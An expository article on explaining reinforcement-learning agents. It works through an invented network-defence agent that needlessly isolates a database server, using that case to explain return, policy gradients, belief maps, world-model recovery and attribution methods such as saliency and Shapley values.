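# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents that give no reasons for their actions

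## What a reinforcement-learning agent is, and what it means to ask why it acted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. In training, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward over time. This often produces a capable agent whose behaviour nobody can readily explain. A research field called explainable reinforcement learning studies this problem. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, on agents that, for example, play Atari games, set traffic lights or respond to power-grid emergencies.

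In an invented example, a company runs a network-defence agent that its engineers trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the network. One night, during a routine backup, the agent cuts the database server off from everything else, although there is no intruder. The company's applications have no database for 40 minutes, until staff reconnect the server. In the morning a reviewer opens the logs and asks why the agent cut the server off.

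### The agent and its vocabulary

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, which here means what machines are running, who has logged in and whether an intruder is inside. The agent usually sees only part of the state. It receives an observation, perhaps the last minute's traffic volumes, failed logins and alerts, and takes an action, such as isolating a server or waiting. The environment then moves to a new state, and during training the agent receives a reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one simulated night. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action.

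The gap between state and observation matters for the database server. In Murphy's example, a robot that sees a door could be in any of several places, each calling for a different action. Similarly, a large night-time transfer out of a database could be a backup or a theft, and the two may look identical if the agent's input does not include the backup schedule. Engineers can reduce this ambiguity by giving the agent its last several observations or giving the policy a memory, so that the action depends on the past hour as well as the past minute.

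Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from some moment *t* onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. Nobody knows the return in advance, so many agents learn to estimate it. A value function gives the return to be expected, on average, from a state *s*, or from taking action *a* in that state, if the agent follows its policy afterwards:

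$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_t \mid (s_t, a_t) = (s, a)\big]$$

To see how such estimates lead to an action, suppose the agent acts once a minute with γ = 0.99, loses 1 point for every minute the database is offline, and loses 500 if an intruder copies the data. Isolating the server means a 40-minute outage, worth about −33 after discounting. Waiting loses no points if the transfer is a backup, but about 452 after discounting if it is a theft that finishes ten minutes later. Let *p* be the share of thefts among the training situations that looked like this one. Q for waiting is −452*p*, so isolation has the higher value when *p* exceeds about 7%. If *p* were 10%, an agent that had learned its task perfectly would isolate the server even though there was a 90% chance that the transfer was a backup. The agent would have only the two values,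 about −33 and −45, with no information about backups or thefts.

Some agents don't have both parts of that pair. Murphy sorts the methods by what the agent learns. A value-based agent learns Q and takes the action with the highest value, so a reviewer can at least see how it scored the alternatives. A policy-based agent learns π directly. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected return, and when the agent acts there may be only a probability for each option. Many such agents also learn V to steady the training, but V scores the situation, so a reviewer can't tell from it what waiting would have earned. A model-based agent learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, and can use those predictions to plan ahead. If the defence agent were model-based, its logs might contain the simulated future in which the data left the building, though that prediction could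 be wrong.

An agent's choice can also depend on chance. Some agents occasionally take a random action to explore, and others draw each action from a set of probabilities. In one of Murphy's examples, two actions with estimated rewards of 4.9 and 5.1 get probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. If the defence agent had been that evenly split, part of the answer to "why isolate and not wait?" would be chance.

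### Five questions in one

"Why did it do that?" can ask for at least five different things.

1. Which inputs did the action depend on? Would the agent have isolated the server if the transfer had been smaller, or had started at noon?
2. Which steps decided the outcome? The isolation began the outage, but the agent may also have had forty chances to undo it.
3. What was the agent aiming at? Training may have shaped it to keep intruders out, to keep alerts quiet, or towards something its designers never considered.
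4. What was computed inside it, between the numbers that went in and the action that came out?
5. Was the action justified, given what was known at the time and the rules in force?

Philosophers make related distinctions about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which someone acts, and explanatory reasons, which explain the action whether or not they favoured it or motivated the person. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful, which is false. His belief that she has been unfaithful explains the killing, and no normative reason favours it. A rationale, meaning an agent's own record of the considerations on which it acted, is a record of motivating reasons. The defence agent keeps no such record,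 so the reviewer is left to ask what caused its action and whether the action was justified.

Whether an action is justified depends on which facts count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which flipping a light switch at home will, by an unforeseeable coincidence, badly burn a neighbour. One ought not to flip the switch given all the facts, but one may given what one knows. Similarly, isolating the database server was plainly a mistake given all the facts, but the 7% threshold above suggests that it need not have been one given what the agent observed. Whether the company was justified is a further question, since it knew when its backups ran and could have included the schedule in the agent's input.

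A thermostat is a useful test of the split because its behaviour has causes but no reasons. When it switches the heating on, the input that mattered was the temperature, and an engineer can trace every step from the sensor to the switch. We can also ask whether it was right to heat the room if, say, the windows were open. Neither inquiry requires us to suppose that the thermostat considered anything. The question about its aims is harder. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we may treat even a thermostat as having beliefs and goals when doing so lets us predict it, a view that the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark* summarises as the "intentional stance".

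*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests when it is useful to say that something has wants. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different signals, and no single physiological explanation covers just those cases. What they have in common is that the animal wants food. A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so one mechanical explanation covers everything it does, and talk of wanting adds nothing. The defence agent could be like either. If it blocks addresses, resets passwords and isolates servers in response to quite different signs of intrusion, knowing its aim would give the reviewer information that a list of triggers would not. If it only isolates whatever sends a lot of data at night, that rule explains everything it does, and talk of an aim adds nothing, as with the thermostat.

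A chess player who moves a knight to f5 by instinct may afterwards give an excellent explanation, about weak squares and a pinned bishop, that anyone can check on the board. The explanation shows that the move was good, but not that weak squares had anything to do with the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with a person who has two reasons for vacuuming early, knows both, and acts on only one.

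*Concepts without intuition lose the game*, a commentary on work by the philosophers Montero and Evans, describes a dispute over how strong players actually choose their moves. Hubert Dreyfus held that experts rarely deliberate. Montero and Evans replied that even intuitive moves are rational, in the sense that the player can justify them. The commentary finds both views too extreme and argues for a mixture of intuition and search. All of them could agree that a given move was sound and still disagree about what produced it. Similarly, the reviewer should expect that someone can make a respectable case for isolating the database server, but that case will not be evidence of what went on in the agent.

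### What explanations of agents offer

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. An intrinsic explanation comes from the policy itself, which must be simple enough to read, like a short decision tree. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as one about a particular server on a particular night, and a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. These terms come from research on ordinary classifiers, and Saulières finds no consensus on how to classify the research on reinforcement learning.

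*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by the part of the agent they explain: the features of the situation that affected one action, the training experiences or parts of the task that led to the behaviour, or the agent's long-term conduct. Saulières sorts methods first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Neither scheme has a category for whether the action was right. Saulières says one group of methods "justifies the agent's decision by providing its future potential impact", but a forecast of benefits does not show that an action was permissible under the company's rules.

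Any explanation can match an agent in two ways. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the agent does, and faithfulness is whether it matches the process that produced the action. The terms are used loosely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports that both are used for how well an explanation captures a model's true underlying behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes them from each other and from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

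Fidelity is the easy one to measure. One trains a surrogate model, a simpler, readable imitation of the agent, and counts how often the two agree. For a local explanation, one counts only inputs close to the one in question. The count can mislead when one action is rare. If the defence agent isolates a server once in 10,000 decisions, a surrogate that always predicts "wait" agrees with it 99.99% of the time but is useless for explaining the incident. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, mentions computing fidelity separately for each class of output as a remedy for such imbalanced data.

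Even perfect agreement between a surrogate and an agent would not show that the surrogate is faithful. Suppose every large transfer in the test data happened at night. A surrogate that looks only at the clock could then match an agent that responds only to volume, and a reviewer who trusted the surrogate would fix the wrong thing. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, inferring faithfulness from fidelity assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

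In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used eleven language models to measure how far agreement on answers extends to agreement on which parts of the input matter. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about a passage, recorded how strongly each leaned towards one answer, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the leaning shifted. For the median pair, one model's leanings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, compared with 45% for the shifts. Some of that gap arises because models can agree on the right answer without matching in finer confidence. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the gap reversed, and the shifts matched more closely than the leanings. These were language models, not control agents, but they show that two systems that usually give the same output can rely on different parts of the input.

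Faithfulness cannot be counted in the same way, because nobody can observe the reasoning process directly and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes researchers relying on proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models, and calls validation an open problem. Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever a model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the tool, even though its highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Milani and colleagues warn that methods trained on human-written examples to put an agent's actions into words may likewise raise trust without any grounding in how the agent decides.

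Researchers developed most of these ideas on classifiers, which give each input one label that doesn't affect the next input. An agent's action changes what it sees next. Once the agent takes the database server offline, the server's traffic drops to zero, and the agent's next forty decisions respond to a network it has altered. Baier, Keane and colleagues observe in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) that finding the features behind one action does not show how that action serves the long-term objective, or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. They add that the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produced it, and the environment may also need explaining, including any mismatch between the agent's model of the world and the world itself. A backup that looks like a theft could be such a mismatch. Only 13 of the roughly 250 papers in Saulières's survey explain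 a sequence of decisions.

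## Why training leaves no record of reasons

Post-hoc explanations work on an agent from outside, after its training has ended. A more direct explanation would be a reason that training stored in the agent and that engineers could read. Whether to expect one depends on what a training step changes, and for the basic methods the derivation is short enough to give in full.

### What one training step changes

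Take a policy-based agent first. Let θ be the parameters of its policy, τ one complete episode, *P*(τ) the probability of that episode when the agent follows the policy, and *G*(τ) the episode's return. Training tries to raise the expected return:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$$

The gradient of *J* is the direction in which small changes to θ raise it fastest. The derivative of log *P* is the derivative of *P* divided by *P*, so

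$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

This is an average over episodes, and engineers can estimate it by running some. The probability of an episode is a long product, in which the policy's probabilities for its actions alternate with the environment's probabilities for its responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they vanish from the gradient and only the policy's terms remain:

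$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, follows this formula directly. It runs an episode and then, for each action that the agent took, adjusts the parameters by a step of size α:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Because the environment's terms dropped out, the agent can learn this way without ever predicting how the network will respond to what it does.

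Suppose the defence agent is choosing between isolating the database server and waiting, and holds one score for each. A standard formula, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities, and equal scores give 0.5 each. For a softmax, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − π for the score of the chosen action and −π for the score of the other. The agent isolates the server, the return is 1, and the step size is 0.1:

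$$\text{isolate: } 0.1 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.5) = +0.05 \qquad \text{wait: } 0.1 \times 1 \times (0 - 0.5) = -0.05$$

The probability of isolating the server in that situation rises from 0.5 to about 0.525.

The return is used only once in this calculation, as a multiplier. A return of 1 for stopping an intruder moves the scores by 0.05, and so does a return of 1 for silencing a noisy alert that the reward function happened to penalise. In its plainest form, REINFORCE also applies the same return to every action in the episode, so a pointless password reset early in a successful night becomes more likely too. Over many episodes these accidental effects tend to cancel out, because the reset occurs on bad nights as well as good ones. Training leaves the agent with a tendency to act in a certain way, but no record of what that tendency was good for.

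*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how much information reinforcement learning provides. When a language model learns by policy gradients, each episode supplies a roughly constant number of bits, however many words the model produces. One of the company's runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. Counting one bit per attempt, which can record whether the attempt succeeded but not why, the run supplied about 320,000 bits.

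*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can work with so little signal because earlier training on text has already given the model most of the ability it needs, and the few bits that reinforcement learning adds all bear on the task. Its author calls this explanation speculative. An agent trained from scratch, as the defence agent was, needs far more episodes.

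Most practical methods refine the multiplier. An actor-critic agent has two networks: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which learns the value function V. Training then multiplies by the advantage, which is the return minus the critic's estimate. In the database example, isolating the server was worth about −33 and waiting about −45. If the agent picks each half the time, V is about −39, and isolating has an advantage of about +6. With the same step size, the score for isolating rises by 0.3 and the score for waiting falls by 0.3. The advantage is a less noisy signal than the return, but it is still a single number.

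The critic is also little help to a reviewer afterwards. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) notes that some agents, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), consult their value function whenever they act, while others, such as those trained with the actor-critic method PPO, use it only for learning. A PPO actor can run without its critic, so engineers often leave the critic out of the version they deploy. The reviewer then can't look up the agent's estimate of how good or bad its situation was. Some agents never had a critic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a move in language-model training towards REINFORCE-style methods, partly because doing without a separate value model saves memory.

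### When the action was a random draw

A policy-gradient agent has to sample its actions during training because it learns about an action only by sometimes taking it. Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that randomised policies are common, especially because they make gradients easier to compute. Many agents keep sampling after deployment.

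Small probabilities add up over a long run of decisions. Suppose that during a large transfer, the defence agent's policy gives isolation a probability of 0.001 each minute. Over an eight-hour backup, the agent makes 480 such decisions, so the chance that it isolates the server at least once is 1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or about 38%.

If the outage began at 2:14 and not 2:13, the only reason is that the random draw came out differently. Training does explain why the probability was 0.001 and not far lower. Perhaps isolation sometimes paid off in similar situations, or perhaps training had not pushed its score down far enough. A softmax never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Engineers can remove the randomness by having the deployed agent always take its most probable action. If they prefer to keep sampling, they can at least log the probabilities, so that a reviewer can distinguish an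 action the policy strongly favoured from an unlikely one that happened to be drawn.

### What a Q-value leaves out

Q-values alone don't always show which outcome an agent was heading for, although agents that learn them look more promising because the scores they act on are predictions. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proved this while trying to explain agents' actions by those outcomes.

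The proof is a counterexample with three states and two trajectories that start in the same state and earn the same return. Suppose an agent starts in state *s*₀, where one action leads to *s*₁ and the other to *s*₂. Either move earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so both Q-values are 1. An agent that always goes to *s*₁ can therefore have the same Q-values as one that always goes to *s*₂, which makes it impossible to determine from those values alone where the agent is heading. Yau and colleagues conclude that engineers must collect the missing information while the agent trains.

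Their proposal is a second table, the belief map *H*. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the map *H*(*s*,*a*) lists every pair of a future state *x* and action *b*, with the number of times the agent can expect to meet that pair. Later visits count for less, by the same discount factor γ that applies to rewards. The map learns alongside the Q-values, from the same experience and with almost the same rule:

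$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a') - H(s,a)\big]$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the action with the highest Q-value there, and **1** is a table with a 1 for the state-action pair the agent has just visited and 0 everywhere else. The first rule moves a prediction of reward towards the reward received plus the discounted prediction from the next state. The second rule does the same with visits instead of rewards.

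Yau and colleagues then prove that the two tables always agree, in the sense that multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up gives the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\; R(x,b)$$

The proof is by induction. If both tables start at zero, the equation holds at the start. Suppose it holds before some update. Multiplying the second rule through by the rewards and summing turns the **1** into *r* and each *H* into the matching *Q*, which gives the first rule. So the equation still holds after the update. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action, and that both tables use the same step sizes and experience.

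With the database figures, the map for waiting would have a weight of about 0.09 on the state in which an intruder has copied the data (a 10% chance, discounted over ten minutes). Multiplying that weight by the penalty of 500 gives the Q-value of −45. The map for isolating the server would have about 33 discounted minutes of downtime, at 1 point each. The maps would show a reviewer that the risk of theft made waiting score worse than isolating the server.

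Yau and colleagues tried the method on small standard tasks, including blackjack. The belief map for blackjack shows the hands that the agent expects to follow if it asks for another card, and a reader can compare it with the known odds. From a total of 13 with no ace, and with every card equally likely, each total from 14 to 21 has a probability of 1/13, and the player goes bust with probability 5/13. If the map differed greatly from those numbers, a reader could tell that the agent's expectations were wrong, which a single Q-value would not show. However, one peer reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the work and published its reviews, wondered why the dealer's hand never changed and did not know how to read two of the blackjack plots.

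A full belief map is also very large. An agent with 1,000 possible situations and 5 actions has 5,000 Q-values, one for each situation-action pair. Its belief map has 5,000 entries for each of those pairs, or 25 million in total. Towers and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown that such maps scale to complex environments.

A belief map records, in a form that people can read, what the agent has learned from experience to expect. Even a perfect map would not be a rationale for the agent's action, because the agent chooses the action from the Q-values and would choose the same one if engineers deleted the map.

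### The objection from simulation

One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked what a belief map offers that a simulation does not. Anyone with a copy of the agent and its environment can start the agent in the situation of interest and record which states it visits. Yau and colleagues answered that a simulation shows what will happen, whereas a belief map shows what the agent learned to expect during training. The two can differ if the agent learned something false about its environment.

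The database server shows why that could matter. If the reviewer replayed the night with the agent waiting instead of isolating the server, the backup would finish and nobody would steal anything. This would establish that the isolation was unnecessary, but not why the agent preferred it. The belief map would show the theft the agent expected. If 10% of such transfers were thefts in the training simulator and almost none are in the company's real network, the reviewer would have found the fault.

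However, the company could also get much of this from the training simulator, if it had kept it. It could run the agent many times from the same observation, make it wait each time, and count the thefts. The belief map adds something only if the simulator no longer exists or if the agent's expectations differ even from the environment it trained in, perhaps because it saw too few examples.

After reading the authors' response, the reviewer accepted that engineers could construct cases in which an agent's expectations don't match reality, but wanted evidence that this happens in realistic settings. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) made the same criticism, calling the mismatch a major underlying assumption that the paper had not made clear at the start. The criticism doesn't affect the proof, but it leaves open how often a reviewer with a good simulator would need a belief map.

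### How far the problem reaches beyond ties

Reviewers also questioned the theorem itself. A counterexample shows only that recovering an agent's intended outcome from its Q-values is sometimes impossible. This counterexample also depends on two policies being exactly equally good, and exact ties are rare in a large network with learned, approximate values. Without a tie, the Q-values determine which action the agent takes in every state, and anyone with an accurate model of the environment can calculate where those actions lead.

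Someone who has an agent's Q-values but no model of the environment cannot work out from them which rewards the agent expects at each step. Towers and colleagues describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down 3.52, so the drone goes down. The two numbers don't show that one route brings a single large reward after several steps and the other a series of small ones. Towers and colleagues modify the agent so that it predicts the next several rewards separately. It then gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for going up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for going down. Each list adds up to the Q-value for that route.

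Engineers can sometimes add this kind of detail after training, so not every explanation in terms of future outcomes has to be planned beforehand. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) treat an already trained policy as a black box and train separate predictors of what will happen one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. The predictors can cover events as well as rewards, and actions that the agent did not take. But they learn from whatever transitions the engineers give them. Like a simulation, they describe where the policy leads, and they could be right even if the agent had learned to expect something else.

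It is harder to determine what the agent had learned to expect, and here the ambiguity does extend well beyond ties. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) studies when two models of an environment lead to the same value calculations. For example, if states *s*₁ and *s*₂ are both worth 1, an action that leads to *s*₁ nine times in ten and otherwise to *s*₂ has the same value as one that leads to *s*₁ one time in ten and otherwise to *s*₂. A single value is therefore compatible with many beliefs about what the action does. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of compatible models shrinks as the models must agree on more policies and more value functions, and that with enough of both, only the true model remains.

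Behaviour can similarly narrow down the possible explanations. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for inferring what people believe about how their controls work from their actions on tasks with known rewards. With one task, many beliefs fit equally well. For example, any action makes sense if the person thought it would lead straight to the target. Using several tasks rules out most such explanations, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions on all of them. When twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to the ground, the inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. The method assumes that people act almost optimally given their beliefs.

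*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can reconstruct how an environment works from the choices of any agent that accepts goals as input and can achieve a wide range of them, each made of many steps. To estimate how often action *a* in state *s* leads to state *x*, the procedure gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: take one opening move and then see *x* follow at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or take a different opening move and see *x* follow more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the opening move for the likelier result. Raising *k* eventually makes it switch moves, and if it switches when *k* is around 30 and *n* is 100, the probability is around 0.3.

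The estimate improves with the agent's skill and with the number of steps it can handle. If the true probability is 0.5, an agent that always does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps allows it to be estimated to within 0.1. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the reconstruction had a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe.

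The procedure reconstructs the real environment, so it could miss an agent's mistaken belief. But Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own picture of the world, including its errors, if we assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that picture. A wide enough range of behaviour can therefore sometimes reveal what an agent expects, even though a single Q-value can't. The defence agent provides very little of this evidence because it has one reward function and takes no other goals, so nobody can offer it bets to find out what it expects.

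### Not guaranteed, but not ruled out

The case against expecting a built-in rationale has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Training selects for return. The return, or an estimate of it, is the only judgement of the agent's behaviour that reaches its parameters.
2. Return does not depend on whether the agent represents a rationale. Two agents that always act alike earn the same on average, whatever goes on inside them.
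3. Therefore training does not guarantee a rationale.

The first premise is true of REINFORCE, actor-critic methods and Q-learning as described above, but designers can make it false. They could reward an agent for reporting on itself as well as for acting, or train it to record something extra, as Yau and colleagues did. The premise also allows for influences other than the return. The network's structure and starting parameters affect which of many equally rewarding solutions training will find, and training may find some kinds of solution more easily than others.

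The second premise compares agents that already behave identically. Two defence agents might isolate the same servers on the same nights, one by acting on a forecast in which data leaves the building and the other by reacting directly to the volume of traffic. Both earn the same return, so the return does not favour either agent during training. They may still differ in how well they would handle a new situation and in how easily training could produce them.

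Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that has to achieve many different long-term goals needs some information about how the world works, and would receive less reward without it. An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no such information. They add that a world model encoded in a policy doesn't prove that the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. A rationale records the considerations on which the agent acted, so the second premise still holds for rationales even where it fails for knowledge of the world.

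Training does not guarantee that an agent has a rationale, but some agents may have one, or something close to it, and researchers have found signs of plans inside trained networks. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from this argument that the defence agent "had no reason" for isolating the server, only that nobody should assume it had one. If training did produce a reason, it would be a pattern of numbers inside the network, and nothing in the training would have made that pattern readable or recorded it in the logs.

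### How planners differ

Some automated decision-making systems do provide a rationale for their actions. A classical planner is a program that starts from an explicit description of a task: the current facts, a goal, and a list of actions with their required conditions and effects. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the facts to the goal. Planning researchers have long attached explanations to plans, as Baier and colleagues describe. These include causal links, which connect an action that brings about a condition to a later action that needs it, and validation structures, which record why the plan as a whole is valid.

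If a planner had been defending the company's network, and its task description had wrongly listed an intruder on the database server, it would have caused the same outage as the learned agent but left a record of why it isolated the server. Its goal would have been a clean server, and its plan would have been to isolate the server, restore it from a safe copy and reconnect it. The plan would have included a causal link from isolating to restoring, because restoring requires a server that the intruder can't reach. A reviewer could have followed that link from the isolation to the restoration, and from there to the goal and the supposed intruder, and found the error in a few minutes.

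The causal links in a planner's record show what each action contributes to the plan, but not why the planner chose that plan when several would have worked. The choice may depend on the order in which it searched. The record is also only as good as the task description, which somebody has to write. Baier and colleagues point out that even a simple list of actions is hard to communicate when it runs to hundreds or thousands of steps.

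Model-based agents fall somewhere in between, because the futures they simulate come from a model they learned. Grimm and colleagues argue that such a model need not describe the environment correctly as long as it gives the right values, and that this helps to explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that plans with a learned model. A reviewer who examined the simulated futures of a similar defence agent might find that they give accurate values for each action but don't show what the agent predicted would happen to the database.

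## Which inputs an action depended on

Anyone with a copy of a learned agent can change its inputs and see whether its action changes, even though the agent leaves no causal link for a reviewer to trace back to a supposed intruder. Attribution methods use such changes to score each part of the input. These scores address only the narrowest of the five questions, and most of the dispute about them is over what else people infer from them.

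### Gradients and perturbations

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. If *f*(*x*) is the agent's score for isolating the server and *x*ᵢ is one input, such as the transfer volume, the saliency of that input is the size of the derivative:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through a neural network gives the derivative of an output with respect to every input. When the input is an image, researchers draw these derivatives over the image as a saliency map.

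A gradient measures only how small changes to an input would affect the output. Suppose the probability of isolation rises from near 0 to near 1 as the transfer passes 50 gigabytes, then levels off. At last night's 400 gigabytes, the gradient is close to zero, even though the agent would have waited if the transfer had been 10 gigabytes. Researchers call this problem saturation.

Perturbation saliency makes a larger change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of an Atari screen at a time and measured how far the agent's scores for its actions moved. Let *I*ₜ be the screen at time *t*, *A*(*I*ₜ) a blurred copy, and *M* a mask that is strongest at the position (*i*,*j*) and fades with distance. The altered screen is

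$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M) + A(I_t) \odot M$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency of the position is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

Here π*ᵤ* is the list of raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, *I*₁:ₜ is every screen so far, and *I*′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the latest screen altered. Repeating the calculation with alterations at different places on the screen gives a map of which parts affect the scores. Using the critic's value estimate instead of the scores gives a second map, of which parts affect the critic.

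The defence agent receives a table of readings, so a reviewer would replace a reading with a typical value instead of blurring it. Suppose last night's scores were 2 for isolating and 0 for waiting, and replacing the transfer volume with an ordinary one changes them to −1 and 1. The saliency of the volume is ½(3² + 1²) = 5. Squaring removes the sign, so the 5 doesn't show whether the volume pushed the agent towards isolation or away from it. A reading can also have a high saliency without affecting the action. If replacing another reading raised both scores by 3, its saliency would be 9, but the probability of isolating the server would stay the same because a softmax depends only on the difference between scores.

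Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to interpret strong agents. In Pong, as an agent lined up a shot that its opponent could not return, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The critic's map highlighted the far left of the wall for about 70 frames, which the researchers interpreted as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

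Greydanus and colleagues also tested saliency maps on agents when they knew what the maps should show. They added pixels to the screen that encoded an expert's preferred move and trained agents to rely on them. The maps helped non-experts notice that the agents were using these pixels. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that they had planted the feature themselves.

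### When either of two alerts is enough

Changing one input at a time gives misleading scores when inputs can stand in for each other. Suppose the agent isolates a server whenever it receives a large-transfer alert (A) or an unusual-hours alert (B), and last night's backup set off both. Let *v*(*C*) be 1 if the agent isolates the server when it receives only the alerts in the set *C*, and 0 if it waits. Then *v* is 0 with no alerts and 1 with A, with B or with both. Removing one alert at a time gives

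$$\text{A: } v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\}) = 0 \qquad \text{B: } v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) = 0$$

Both alerts score zero, although the agent would have waited if neither had fired.

Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. If *F* is the set of all inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

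The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *C* come before *i*. The value is therefore the average amount the input adds when the inputs arrive in a random order. Two alerts, A and B, can arrive in two orders. A adds 1 if it comes first, because it changes the action from waiting to isolating, and 0 if it comes after B. Its average is therefore ½, as is B's.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* why people regard this division as fair. Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. The scores add up to the total effect, interchangeable inputs get equal scores, an input that never makes a difference gets zero, and when two games are added together, each input's score is the sum of its scores in the separate games. In their example, three parties in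 a parliament hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties make a majority, so each has a value of one third.

The zeros show that suppressing one of the alerts during backups would not have prevented the outage. The halves show that the two alerts account for the whole decision and contributed equally, not that removing one would have halved the chance of isolation. If the agent instead isolated a server only when both alerts fired, whichever alert arrived last would add 1. The Shapley values would be the same as before, but the right repair would be different.

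| The agent isolates the server if | Score from removing one alert | Shapley value | Would suppressing one alert have prevented the outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| either alert fires | 0 each | ½ each | No |
| both alerts fire | 1 each | ½ each | Yes |

A reviewer who has a copy of the agent can tell these cases apart by running it on all four combinations and calculating *v*({A,B}) − *v*({A}) − *v*({B}) + *v*(∅). The result is −1 when either alert is enough and +1 when the agent needs both.

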